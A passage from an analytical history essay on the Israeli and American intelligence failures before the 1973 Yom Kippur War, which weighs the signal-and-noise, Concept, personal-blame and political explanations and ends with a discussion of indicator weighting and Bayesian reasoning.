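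Better evidence comes from people who saw some of the same signs and judged them differently. Lieutenant Siman-Tov of Southern Command suspected that the Egyptian exercise was camouflage. According to testimony reported by Cohen (2014), Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who headed AMAN's signals intelligence, told the Commission that the information had been good and plentiful enough for a timely warning. Ben-Porat was speaking after the attack, and he had a reason to rate the information highly because his own unit had collected some of it. Siman-Tov's memoranda carry more weight because he wrote them before the attack.

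### The American failure

American intelligence was just as surprised. In December 1973 a staff serving all the US intelligence agencies completed a post-mortem for William Colby, the director of central intelligence. Shryock (1977) reports in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* that the staff read all the relevant intelligence the agencies had published from May to early October, went through thousands of individual reports and interviewed scores of officers and officials. Shryock had much of the responsibility for the programme, and he wrote from memory and press reports.

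The staff found that analysts had received a great deal of information pointing to an attack but had predicted, almost without qualification, that there would be none. No office responsible for finished analysis had issued an official warning. The staff attributed the error to the analysts' reasoning that an attack would end in disaster for the Arabs, that any rational person could see this, and that Sadat and Assad were rational and so would not attack.

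The Concept allowed that Egypt's ground forces could cross the canal, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said flatly in a joint study in July 1973 that the Egyptian army could not cross in force. The Americans also assumed that a leader who expected to lose on the battlefield had no reason to fight. But Sadat might rationally start a war he expected to lose in order to make the great powers impose a settlement.

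American analysts had already considered this possibility. They wrote in a joint estimate of May 1973 that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences" (quoted in Penney, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). On 31 May the State Department's intelligence bureau went further and put the chance of war by autumn at better than even. Roger Merrick, who wrote the bureau's memorandum, reasoned that Sadat had exhausted his political alternatives and would fight to draw in the great powers, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which published it. The post-mortem staff called the memorandum a "case of wisdom lost".

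They could not fully explain the loss. By 30 September even Merrick's bureau thought an attack "dubious", although he later recalled that the bureau kept arguing with the department's Near East office until the war began. Shryock thought previous false alarms had made the analysts sceptical of new ones, and the long record of Arab defeats had strengthened their faith in Israeli superiority.

American analysts also discounted warnings in the ways AMAN did. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes the agency's assessment of 30 September, in which analysts called the Egyptian and Syrian moves "very ominous" but concluded from Sadat's political activity since the spring that the Arabs were not ready for war. The day before, a CIA report to a restricted circle had described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along 80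 kilometres of the Golan. Brigade commanders already had their orders. Penney notes that this and other reports did not change the analysts' position.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, disagreed. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, uses the agency's internal histories to argue that it had concluded by September, partly from changes in Egyptian communications security, that Egypt would attack in early October. The rules of the time barred the NSA from issuing finished assessments, so it sent the CIA about 200 separate reports a week, more than most analysts could digest. On 4 October it took the unusual step of sending a young briefer to persuade the CIA's analysts, but they still took the intercepts for signs of an exercise. Most of those reports remain classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the intercepts distinguished an attack from an exercise.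 The NSA's historians also had an interest in showing that their agency was right.

On 6 October, the day of the attack, the CIA wrote that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. After news of the fighting reached Washington later that day, the Watch Committee, the joint body for which the American indicator list had been compiled, reported that it could find no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive. It thought each side had more likely been reacting to the other's moves, though it said the Arabs might have been preparing a raid.

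### How far the two countries relied on each other

American analysts relied heavily on Israel for data and judgements. Penney writes that they tended to assume Israel would detect any major attack and would ask for American help. They therefore took Israeli calm as evidence of safety. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his under secretary also felt no alarm, because the Israelis kept assuring them that there was no danger. When war came, Kissinger told President Nixon in *Arab-Israeli Fighting* (1973) that the Israelis had reversed their assessment only that morning. Ray Cline, who had signed Merrick's memorandum, complained during the war that the Israelis had brainwashed the Americans after brainwashing themselves.

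Vanetik and Shalom argue that the American failure in turn helped strengthen AMAN's mistaken Concept. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the Israelis were wavering in the last days before the war and asked Washington for guidance, but received none.

Each service could therefore take the other's calm as confirmation of its own view. But the two estimates were not independent, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

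However, Cline's complaint overstates how much the Americans borrowed from the Israelis. They had their own assumption about Arab rationality, their own low opinion of the Egyptian army, and their own intercepts. Kissinger also added to the trouble by not telling the CIA that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had warned him in June that war was coming. A historian in the CIA collection infers that Israel's leaders might have understated their alarm so that Washington would not press them for concessions. He bases this on Kissinger's account, and Kissinger had reason to want others to share the blame.

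### The charge of hindsight

The Commission's critics object that its members judged the failure with hindsight. The Israeli journalist Amnon Lord, in *Intelligence Failure or Paralysis?*, accepts that Israel had plenty of intelligence and alerts, but wants the failure judged by the conditions of 1973 and not by asking "what if". An investigator who knows that the attack came on 6 October can easily pick out the reports that pointed to it and ignore the rest. Heuer reviews experiments in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how foreseeable it had been. Even the American post-mortem staff, in a passage Penney quotes, admitted that what seemed clear to them "did not, could not" have seemed so clear before the war.

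Shryock heard the same complaint about a later post-mortem, on the Cyprus crisis of 1974, and answered that post-mortems use hindsight by definition. This is true, but hindsight may still have distorted the verdict.

A better reply relies only on what people wrote or knew before the attack. During the Soviet evacuation, for example, AMAN's analysts had named in advance the further evidence that would suggest Moscow expected war. They received that evidence within hours but did not change their own estimate of the likelihood of war.

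The Commission also judged Elazar by a standard that did not require him to foresee the war. It held that he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. In its view, he should then have recommended an extensive one on 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Israel's leaders had grounds for this precaution, because Shalev had told them on 3 October that both Arab armies were able to attack.

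These examples show that AMAN handled particular signs badly, but not that an analyst who handled them better would have been confident of war. The Commission was investigating a crisis that had ended in an attack, but AMAN had reasoned in much the same way in December 1972 and May 1973, when no attack came. An investigator given the files on all three crises, with the outcomes removed, might have struggled to tell which one ended in war. Some scholars therefore blame the mixture of true signals and misleading noise more than the Concept.

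## The view that the signs were too ambiguous

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) brought the terms "signal" and "noise" into the study of surprise attacks. Her subject was the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. A signal is evidence that points to the danger actually coming, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had never had such a complete picture of an enemy. In her view, they missed the attack because the signals were mixed with too much noise, and nobody could reliably tell the two apart until afterwards.

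### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, and by late November 1941 Washington expected Japan to attack somewhere. Many signs pointed south, towards British and Dutch territory in Asia, and others towards Soviet Siberia. Reports from the war in Europe competed for the same officials' attention. There had been three alerts since June. To protect the source, only a few people saw the decoded messages, and only briefly. Each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. Wohlstetter found that no person or agency ever had all the signals at once. None of the last estimates of Japan's likely targets included Pearl Harbor.

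Even the most suggestive signals had innocent explanations. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs at the end of November. Its carriers then kept radio silence while shore stations sent false traffic. Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, assumed that the carriers were in Japanese home waters. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty told them to disregard it because he thought the aircraft were American bombers arriving from the mainland.

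An ambiguous signal can still carry information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later mathematical study, concludes that analysts should have learned a good deal from the fleet's silence. The carriers might have been in port, but an approaching fleet would also have had reason to stay silent. The study adds that even an unlikely attack can deserve a warning if its consequences would be grave enough.

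Wohlstetter also observed that people attend to signals that support what they already believe about an enemy, and the economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to her book, blamed a "poverty of expectations". Wohlstetter differs from the Agranat Commission mainly over how much an open-minded analyst could have achieved. The Commission thought AMAN's evidence was good enough to support a warning, whereas she doubted that a signal's meaning is clear before the event.

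Her account needs adjusting somewhat to fit 1973. The Americans expected war and looked for it in the wrong place. Israel's relevant reports were seldom lost among reports about other continents. Israel knew where the Egyptian and Syrian armies stood and had their war plans, but did not know whether they would attack, because the same guns and bridging equipment could serve an exercise, a defence or an assault.

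### The contrary evidence in 1973

In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, the historian Avi Shlaim applied Wohlstetter's argument to the Agranat Commission. He found its analysis of AMAN's rigid thinking convincing, but thought the commissioners had dwelt on the signals that later proved true and underrated the many that pointed the other way. Some of these arose by chance, and Egypt and Syria created others. In September 1973 the Arabs welcomed Kissinger's peace initiatives. They also planted stories in a Lebanese newspaper about Soviet equipment decaying in the canal zone. Syria dug in its tanks as if to resist an attack. Shlaim even counted the kidnapping of Soviet Jews by Palestinian gunmen in Austria as a decoy.

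Interest in peace talks should not have reassured a careful analyst, because a government planning a surprise attack has as much reason to welcome them as a government that wants peace. The dug-in tanks support Shlaim's case better. They looked defensive, and Syria had reason to be on the defensive after losing 13 aircraft to Israel that month. This holds whether Syria meant the tanks to deceive or, as Gilboa's account implies, was only being cautious.

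The Egyptian exercise was a stronger reason to doubt that war was coming. Copple writes that Egypt had held such exercises yearly since the late 1960s so that Israel would get used to seeing troops mass at the canal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise. Two days before the attack, it announced that it had released 20,000 of them, which made an attack seem less likely. In Copple's view, Egypt could leave some of its preparations visible as long as it supplied enough contrary information to stop Israel from calling up its reserves in time.

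However, a good cover story can make the evidence seem clearer than it is. Shlaim cites Barton Whaley's study of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, which attributes Stalin's surprise to German deception that *reduced* the ambiguity of the warnings. AMAN's behaviour fits Whaley's account better than Wohlstetter's in this respect, because its analysts reported that Egypt was holding an exercise, not that they were confused.

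### The Concept as a working assumption

In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, the Israeli defence columnist Amir Oren (2023) defends the Concept itself. The Hebrew word for it, *konzepzia*, originally meant a set of connected working assumptions and only later became an insult. Oren argues that governments cannot plan without such assumptions, and that some will turn out wrong. He also thinks the Concept was unusually well founded, because it came from Marwan's reports.

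Oren concedes that the Concept needed constant updating and that the Israelis failed to update it. They did not fully allow for the possibility that Sadat would fight before he had the weapons he wanted if he was desperate enough. They also misjudged the Scud missiles. Intelligence officers argued over whether the missiles had arrived and whether Soviet instructors controlled them, and decided that Egypt probably could not use them yet.

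These concessions weaken the defence considerably. The Agranat Commission criticised AMAN for keeping an assumption that had become obsolete, not for having one. Oren shows that the Concept was reasonable when AMAN adopted it. To excuse its use in October 1973, he would also have to show that AMAN had no good reason to revise it after learning in January that Sadat had changed his policy.

Oren's more original claim is that Israel's worst assumption was about its own army. He writes that about 36 hours before the attack, Israel's leaders stopped relying on AMAN's low estimate of the risk of war and began to treat war as possible. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular troops would hold. Oren says they also avoided moving forces to the front, which conflicts with Even's account of Elazar reinforcing both fronts. In both accounts, though, the reserves stayed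 at home. If Oren is right about the leaders' reasoning, a somewhat higher estimate from AMAN might have changed little.

### Why Betts thought failures inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the American political scientist Richard Betts (1978) drew a general argument from such cases, naming three obstacles to accurate warning. First, the evidence is ambiguous, because there is too much of it, there is too little, or it conflicts. Second, analysts respond to such evidence by hedging their judgements, which lets leaders find support for whatever they already prefer. Third, reforms decay. A new procedure takes time and money every day, while the failure it guards against may not recur for years, so busy officials gradually stop following it.

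Betts thought that leaders' preconceptions did more damage than analysts' failure to notice evidence. He also thought that the usual cures create new problems:

| Proposed cure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst about every threat | Precautions are expensive, and constant alarms make people less sensitive to real danger |
| Merge or streamline agencies | Bureaucratic rivalry returns, and cuts in staff create new weaknesses |
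| Let several advisers argue competing views before the leader | The leader faces more ambiguity and can choose the view that suits existing policy |
| Appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view | Colleagues may dismiss objections that they know are compulsory, and later ignore serious ones |
| Teach leaders to recognise their own preconceptions | Few leaders have the time or the interest |

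Israel had already suffered one of these harms. Michael Handel, an Israeli scholar of surprise attacks, told Betts that Elazar lost credibility when the alarm of spring 1973 proved false. Handel said that Elazar could therefore no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October.

Betts also used the war as evidence about reorganising intelligence. The Agranat Commission wanted Israel to have an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and more assessment outside the army. Betts pointed out that the United States already had counterparts to these bodies, and its agencies had also failed to predict the attack. This counts against the idea that competing agencies would have been enough. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Americans relied partly on Israeli judgements, and their errors might have been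 different if AMAN had been alarmed.

Betts's emphasis on leaders fits some other cases better than the 1973 war. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, applies Betts's theory to the 11 September 2001 attacks and argues that American presidents had understood the threat from al-Qaeda but responded too slowly. In Israel, the analysts called war improbable, and ministers believed them for most of the crisis.

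Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, reduces Betts's position to the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. If the first half is true, finding accurate signals in AMAN's files does not show that AMAN was unusually careless, since an investigator would find them after any major failure. But the second half concerns failures in general, and a particular failure may still result from carelessness. Betts himself did not think reform was useless. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of his later book, quotes his view that the inherent obstacles to good intelligence are very resistant but "not immune to defeat".

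### Planning without reliable warning

If attacks will sometimes come as a surprise, a country's defence should not depend on predicting them. Wohlstetter wrote that "our plans must work without" certainty about an enemy's intentions. One of her reasons was that analysts must base predictions on moves the enemy can still reverse. In Oren's account, if Israel had mobilised, Sadat could have called off the attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and waited for another chance. A correct warning would then have looked like a false alarm. Shlaim concluded more generally that successful warnings may be impossible to distinguish from failures.

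Schelling added that people often cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, "which is usually too late". Davis (2002), writing for the CIA's school for analysts, describes the same difficulty for analysts, who may warn too late if they wait for hard evidence and may not be believed if they warn without it. He cites a 1996 working group that wanted to judge a warning system by whether the country had been appropriately prepared, even if the attack itself came as a surprise.

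Copple applies the argument to present-day military planning. She attended a meeting where American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes they agreed less than when they started. Each had a different idea of which event would prove that war was coming, so a plan that waited for unambiguous warning would have had no agreed starting point. She wants planners to act on ambiguous warning instead, based on the enemy's posture and its readiness to start a war.

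For Israel this would have meant planning to hold the front with regular troops alone, and stationing larger forces there whenever the opposing armies grew. But with four-fifths of its army in civilian jobs, Israel could not mobilise for every Egyptian exercise, and Betts's objection to assuming the worst applies here too. A government has to compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of attack and the loss the precaution would prevent. If mobilising costs one unit and would prevent a loss of twenty in a war, it is worthwhile at any probability of war above 5%, far below the level at which an analyst would predict war.

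Preparation also involves more than timing. Shlaim notes that the density of Egyptian and Syrian anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles caught the Israeli army unprepared. An earlier call-up would have put more men at the front, but still without a way to counter those missiles.

On planning without reliable warning the two sides largely agree, since the Agranat Commission also faulted the army for depending on AMAN's promise.

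### The evidence by 5 October

The main objection to the ambiguity view is that by 5 October the signs were unusually numerous and specific. They included Syria's war plan, the Soviet evacuation and, that afternoon, the Iraqi ambassador's telegram. Betts conceded part of this in a note to his article. Much like the Agranat Commission, he attributed the failure of 1973 largely to officials who disregarded warning indicators because finished assessments contradicted them.

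Some people also reached the right conclusion in advance. Jewish Virtual Library reports that an NSA intern believed in September that war was imminent, and that others in the agency gradually came to agree. She was the briefer who failed to persuade the CIA on 4 October. Her correct forecast does not prove that the evidence was clear, since in a large enough group somebody will usually be predicting war. Her colleagues' gradual agreement is somewhat better evidence, because they presumably had reasons to change their minds.

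Defenders of the ambiguity view reply that military preparations fit an exercise as well as an attack. An army rehearsing a canal crossing needs bridges, ammunition and reservists, and Egypt had rehearsed before without attacking. This plausibly explains most of what Israel photographed on the Egyptian side. It is less convincing for the sealed orders and the unusually light radio traffic, and it does not explain why the Soviet Union would evacuate families from both Egypt and Syria when only Egypt was holding an exercise.

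AMAN's confidence is harder to defend than its failure to predict war. Truly ambiguous evidence barely changes an estimate, so an analyst with good grounds for a very low prior could still have called war unlikely on 5 October. But those grounds had weakened since January, and several of the latest signs were more probable before a war than before an exercise. They should have raised the estimate, though by how much would have to be calculated. Ambiguity cannot explain why AMAN held back the Iraqi telegram overnight or left its listening devices switched off for most of the week. Particular officers made those decisions, and some historians think the surprise was mainly their fault.

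## The view that particular officials and leaders failed

Bar-Joseph reports that by 5 October 1973 five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in AMAN's research division thought war was certain or highly likely. Their readers in the government and the army saw only the judgement in paragraph 40 of that day's review, which called the probability of war "low". If Bar-Joseph is right, most of the people who had worked with the Concept had already given it up, and a few officers stopped their warning from getting out.

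Replying to critics in *Roundtable 10-15*, by Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), he also points out that Zeira and Colonel Ben-Porat of signals intelligence faced a similar mixture of signals and noise but came to very different conclusions. In his view, Wohlstetter's theory therefore cannot explain the failure. He goes further in a book that INSS's *Sudden Attack* reviews, arguing that warning often fails because of conscious acts by the heads of intelligence services.

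However, the count of five in six conflicts with testimony from inside the division. Lieutenant Colonel Yona Bandman, who headed the Egyptian desk, told the Agranat Commission that on 5 October most analysts still took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, according to Bob in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. Bandman had an interest in saying so, because a shared mistake reflects less badly on him. But Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of AMAN's collection department, also says in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* that officers at Shalev's meetings were free to object to AMAN's estimate, and that nobody raised a hand.

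Silence at a meeting is weak evidence of agreement if people are penalised for objecting. Zeira's nephew, Yosef Zeira, who ran AMAN's double-agent unit, testified that he had to leave a meeting because he would not take back a dissenting opinion. The head of naval intelligence, Avraham Luntz, thought the Egyptian movements were more than an exercise and warned the navy's commander on 30 September. So some officers certainly disagreed with the estimate before the war, but it is less certain that nearly all the senior analysts did.

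### The special means of collection

The best evidence against Zeira personally concerns the listening devices that Israel had hidden in Egypt. AMAN called them the special means of collection, and the few ministers who knew of them thought of them as an insurance policy. Their exact nature is still secret. The American journalist Howard Blum, quoted in Israel Hayom, describes battery-powered devices attached to telephone and telex cables buried in the sand outside Cairo. He says they could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones were.

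In May 1973 the devices gave AMAN evidence that an Egyptian exercise was only an exercise. Senior officers came to expect the devices to give at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack. That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes it as one of the devices, while Israel Hayom says it was not directly connected to them. From then on AMAN switched the devices on for only a few hours every few weeks, and only Zeira could authorise more. He had reason to be careful, since the batteries ran down quickly and replacing them would have taken a commando raid.

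Colonel Yossi Langotsky commanded the unit that operated the devices. He says that Ben-Porat and the head of collection, Colonel Menachem Digli, asked Zeira several times in the week before the war to turn the devices on. Digli argued that they had been built for exactly this sort of uncertainty, but Zeira refused.

His superiors thought the devices were working. Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that they had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the Commission he had been "completely certain" that they were on. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

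Because of this misunderstanding, Elazar took the absence of any warning from the devices to mean that everything was all right, as he later told Ben-Porat. Silence from working devices would have been some evidence against an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would pick up a clear sign before six in ten real attacks and never raise a false alarm. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and would lower an estimated 20% chance of attack to about 9%. But a device that is off stays silent whether or not an attack is coming, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should remain at 20%. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, calls this breakdown in communication the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its decision not to mobilise.

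When the Commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted Elazar, he replied that he did not refer decisions within his own authority to his superiors. That explains why he decided alone, but not why he left his superiors with a false belief. He also testified that he had regarded certain excellent sources as his own insurance in case his research staff were wrong. Bar-Joseph takes these sources to be the devices and asks why Zeira left them off if he valued them so highly.

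Forty years after the war, Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that the devices ran from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday 5 October and picked up nothing of value. Kipnis, a historian who puts most of the blame on politicians, says he has seen a telegram sent to Digli that Friday afternoon, listing the lines monitored and the meagre results. Langotsky says Zeira had approved only a technical check, to end by 6 a.m. If so, the devices had been off for at least three hours when Zeira answered Dayan. Bar-Joseph says a malfunction kept one of them on for several hours longer.

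These accounts disagree about one night, but the devices were not in use in any of them from Monday to Thursday afternoon, when the Egyptian exercise was under way and Digli and Ben-Porat were asking for them to be used. According to Ben-Porat, Elazar said he had asked Zeira twice between 1 and 6 October whether AMAN was using all its sources, and that Zeira had said yes. If Zeira said yes on Tuesday, he misled his commander, though he might have had some basis for saying it on Friday morning.

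The devices probably would not have revealed the attack. Colonel Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting electronic intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks they would have added nothing dramatic. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel was listening, so they used a written order, sent in envelopes, to turn the exercise into an attack. Uri Naaman, a former lieutenant in the unit, recalls that the devices confirmed real preparations for war when AMAN turned them on, only hours before the attack. But most Egyptian soldiers were just learning of the war by then, so his account is weak evidence of what an operator would have heard on Tuesday. Israel may have lost little information because Zeira left the devices off, but his superiors believed they were on, which gave them unfounded confidence.

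### Need for cognitive closure

Bar-Joseph explains Zeira's conduct partly by his personality. He and Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist who helped develop the concept of need for cognitive closure, argue in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003) that a strong need for closure made Zeira and Bandman hold on to the view that war was unlikely. People with this trait want a firm answer to a question and are uncomfortable leaving it open. Psychologists say they tend to "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze" on it.

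Some of the testimony supports this view. Naaman says that Zeira shouted at Digli for asking him to activate the devices. When Ben-Porat wanted to call up 100 to 150 reservists to strengthen his unit, Zeira refused to let him call up any and told him that intelligence was supposed to "calm the nerves of the country".

But this reasoning is partly circular. Historians infer the trait from Zeira's refusal to reconsider, and use it to explain the refusal. An independent measurement would avoid the problem, but psychologists published the standard questionnaire for this trait only in the 1990s. Knowing the outcome also affects the diagnosis. Zeira had been just as dismissive of the danger in December 1972, and if October 1973 had passed quietly too, the same manner might have earned him a reputation for steady nerves.

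Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott later tried to test the role of personality by comparing failures with successes. Their Israeli example of a success dates from 12 October 1973, six days into the war, when Mossad officers interrupted their chief at a meeting of Meir's inner circle with a report that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. The leaders believed this warning, and Israel had time to prepare. Jervis, introducing the reviews of Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book in *Roundtable 10-15*, welcomed the comparison and admitted that he had studied only failures.

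The reviewers doubted that personality explained the difference. Jeffrey Friedman observed that signs of an attack are easier to dismiss in peacetime than during a war. Joshua Rovner asked what evidence could prove the theory wrong. For example, the theory attributes Stalin's surprise in June 1941 largely to his narcissism and paranoia, but then needs a further trait, a fear of being mistaken, to explain why he listened to his intelligence officers that autumn. Rovner also suggested a simpler reason for Zeira's confidence, which was that his earlier reassurances had proved correct and encouraged him to see himself as a bulwark against alarmism. Keren Yarhi-Milo pointed to the Israeli army's culture, which glorified officers who trusted their own judgement, and asked whether such influences might confound the result.

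The American failure is also hard to explain this way. CIA analysts did not work for Zeira, yet most of them expected no war either, and their reliance on AMAN was only part of the reason.

Zeira's decisions can be judged without judging his character. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Shalev wrote to the Commission that an officer read Zeira the Iraqi ambassador's telegram word for word, and that Zeira then ordered the delay. Zeira said he did not remember giving the order. He added that his staff had not thought the telegram changed the existing estimate and might have been hoping for something more significant. This answer suggests the error of counting the prior twice.

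### The political explanation

Yigal Kipnis, a former air force pilot who teaches at the University of Haifa, blames Meir and Dayan more than AMAN. In *The October 1973 War*, Kipnis (2023) starts from Meir's television broadcast on the first evening of the war and believes her statement to Israelis that "We were not surprised."

In his account, the failure began in February 1973, when Sadat's adviser Hafez Ismail held two days of secret talks with Kissinger. Ismail wanted to agree on the principles of a peace with Israel by September. Egypt insisted on sovereignty over Sinai, but Ismail suggested that it could for a long period accept recognition of that sovereignty without a full Israeli withdrawal. He also indicated that Egypt would make a separate agreement without waiting for Syria. Kissinger told Nixon that he now saw "a glimmer of how we might do it".

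Kissinger put the idea to Meir on 28 February and she rejected it. In his memorandum to Nixon of 6 March, he was less encouraging, describing Ismail's opening positions as no different from Egypt's earlier ones. Kipnis thinks Kissinger added that sentence because he now knew how firmly Meir was opposed. Kissinger and Nixon then left the matter until after the Israeli election at the end of October. Meanwhile, Sadat was preparing a limited war in case diplomacy failed.

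Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that the Agranat Commission protected ministers by portraying them as wholly dependent on AMAN. Oren writes that Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff who sat on the Commission, went easy on Meir because he hoped to join her cabinet. In Oren's view, Meir and Dayan thought that acting on the signs three weeks before an election would do more harm than doing nothing. Zeira told the Commission that he accepted part of the blame, but he put at least as much on the politicians, whom he called active partners in the misjudgement.

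Kipnis claims more boldly that politicians had decided long before October that Israel would neither mobilise its reserves nor strike first. Meir's refusal to strike first fits this claim well, because she held to it even after Marwan's final warning. But she approved a large mobilisation within hours of that warning. Elazar had not mobilised the reserves the day before because, by Gilboa's account, he expected AMAN to warn him in time. Meir's broadcast is also weak evidence for the claim, because she had known of the coming attack since early that morning, and a prime minister has good reason to sound prepared on the first night of a war. Three days before the broadcast, she had thanked Shalev for calming her.

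Daigle (2014), in *Review Essay on Yigal Kipnis. 1973*, finds Kipnis convincing on the missed chance for peace but disputes his claim that Nixon, Kissinger and Meir reached a secret understanding in December 1971. Under this understanding, Israel could avoid serious negotiations for two years and still receive American aircraft. Daigle found no mention of it in American records, although the only American record of the meeting is a patchy tape. He concludes that the understanding existed only in Israeli minds, but thinks the belief still mattered because it made Meir and Dayan more inclined to ignore warnings of war. Daigle blames the diplomatic stalemate mainly on Kissinger, who preferred stability in the region to a settlement.

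Israel's refusal to negotiate may explain why Egypt attacked, but not why Israel was unready, since ministers who had turned down Sadat's offer had more reason than before to expect a war. Kipnis told Israel Hayom that Dayan expected another round of diplomacy and did not think Sadat would jeopardise it by attacking. If so, the ministers had a prevailing assumption of their own, and they too used it to discount the signs.

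Secrecy may also have made AMAN's estimate worse. Partners for Progressive Israel, a campaign group sympathetic to Kipnis, writes that Meir shared Kissinger's reports of Sadat's overtures with only two colleagues. Any analyst who didn't know of the overtures could not consider their rejection when judging whether Sadat would fight.

### Was Marwan a double agent?

Zeira later accused Marwan of being a double agent. If he was, much of the blame would shift to Egyptian deception. Some of Marwan's record could support the accusation. The war he warned of in spring 1973 did not happen, and his final warning came late and gave the wrong hour.

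Marwan's error about the hour is weak evidence that he was a double agent, since nobody had told him of the late change. His other reports are harder to reconcile with Zeira's theory. If Egypt had planted him to keep Israel believing in the Concept, it would probably not have let him report in 1973 that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles gave his army enough cover to cross the canal. Nor would it have wanted him to warn the Mossad on the last night, when Israel could still begin to mobilise. A double agent might give a late warning to protect his reputation, but this one deprived Egypt of several hours of surprise.

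Even if Zeira were right about Marwan, AMAN would still be at fault, because it kept relying on Marwan's older reports after Marwan himself had contradicted them. Kipnis leaves open whether Marwan was loyal and, as Daigle notes, treats the question as secondary to the political failure.

### Records that could settle the dispute

AMAN's working papers from the first days of October would be the best test of Bar-Joseph's claim. If dated notes show that five analysts thought war likely, and drafts show who kept that judgement out of the review, the fault lies with particular officers. If the drafts match paragraph 40, the analysts shared the error, even if they later remembered otherwise. The listening devices' operating log would show when they were on. To show that Zeira deceived Elazar, historians would also need a record made at the time of what Elazar asked and what Zeira answered.

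Kipnis's case depends on what ministers told the army. It would be much stronger if historians found an order from before October forbidding mobilisation, or a request from Elazar that Dayan turned down before the morning the war began. Minutes showing that ministers waited because they trusted AMAN would count against it. The messages that Kissinger and Ismail exchanged just before the war might show whether Dayan had grounds to expect more talks, but historians have found that they are still classified. Egyptian intelligence files could show whether anyone in Cairo was directing Marwan.

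## How far the signs of October 1973 should have moved a careful analyst

Critics who blame the Concept, or Zeira, assume that the reports of early October justified a higher estimate of the probability of war. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase, but it requires probabilities that nobody at AMAN is known to have written down. Any figures used for 1973 are therefore illustrative. They are still useful, because only some conclusions hold across a wide range of figures.

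### What the weighting experiment showed

Ten years before the war, Ramsey and Boerner tried to measure how well American indicators separated one danger from another. They compared 28 of the 123 indicators with seven hypotheses about what the Communist countries might be doing. Three of these were routes to general war, through a planned surprise attack, a pre-emptive attack or a limited war that escalated. The others were limited war, guerrilla war, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and the use of troops to put down an internal conflict.

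Five people familiar with warning work weighed every indicator against every hypothesis, making 196 judgements each. A weight of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, 0 that it made no difference, and −2 that it counted strongly against. The judges agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on some. Ramsey and Boerner asked for written reasons and found that some of the disagreement arose because the judges had understood the same hypothesis to mean different events. New weights removed much of that disagreement, but some differences of opinion remained.

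Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the weights for eight of the indicators and drew a profile for each hypothesis. Limited war and guerrilla war had the most similar profiles, so an analyst relying on those eight indicators would have had trouble telling them apart. The profiles for the diplomatic crisis and the internal conflict were also similar, though less so. The three routes to general war each had a distinct profile.

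Even a strongly weighted indicator may thus fail to distinguish a hypothesis from its nearest rival. An army might introduce new cryptographic systems as a precaution before a surprise attack, for example, or for several other reasons. So it makes little sense to call an indicator diagnostic without saying which two hypotheses it is supposed to distinguish.

The experiment is of little help with AMAN's problem, which was to tell an attack from an exercise, because none of the seven hypotheses was a large exercise. It also recorded five people's opinions without checking them against events. Ramsey and Boerner themselves noted that the judges had considered each indicator alone, although analysts usually see several together, and that the weights took no account of how likely each indicator was to occur or how easily anyone would detect it. A weight of +2 therefore leaves out how often the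 indicator appears when the hypothesis is false, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

### Strong priors

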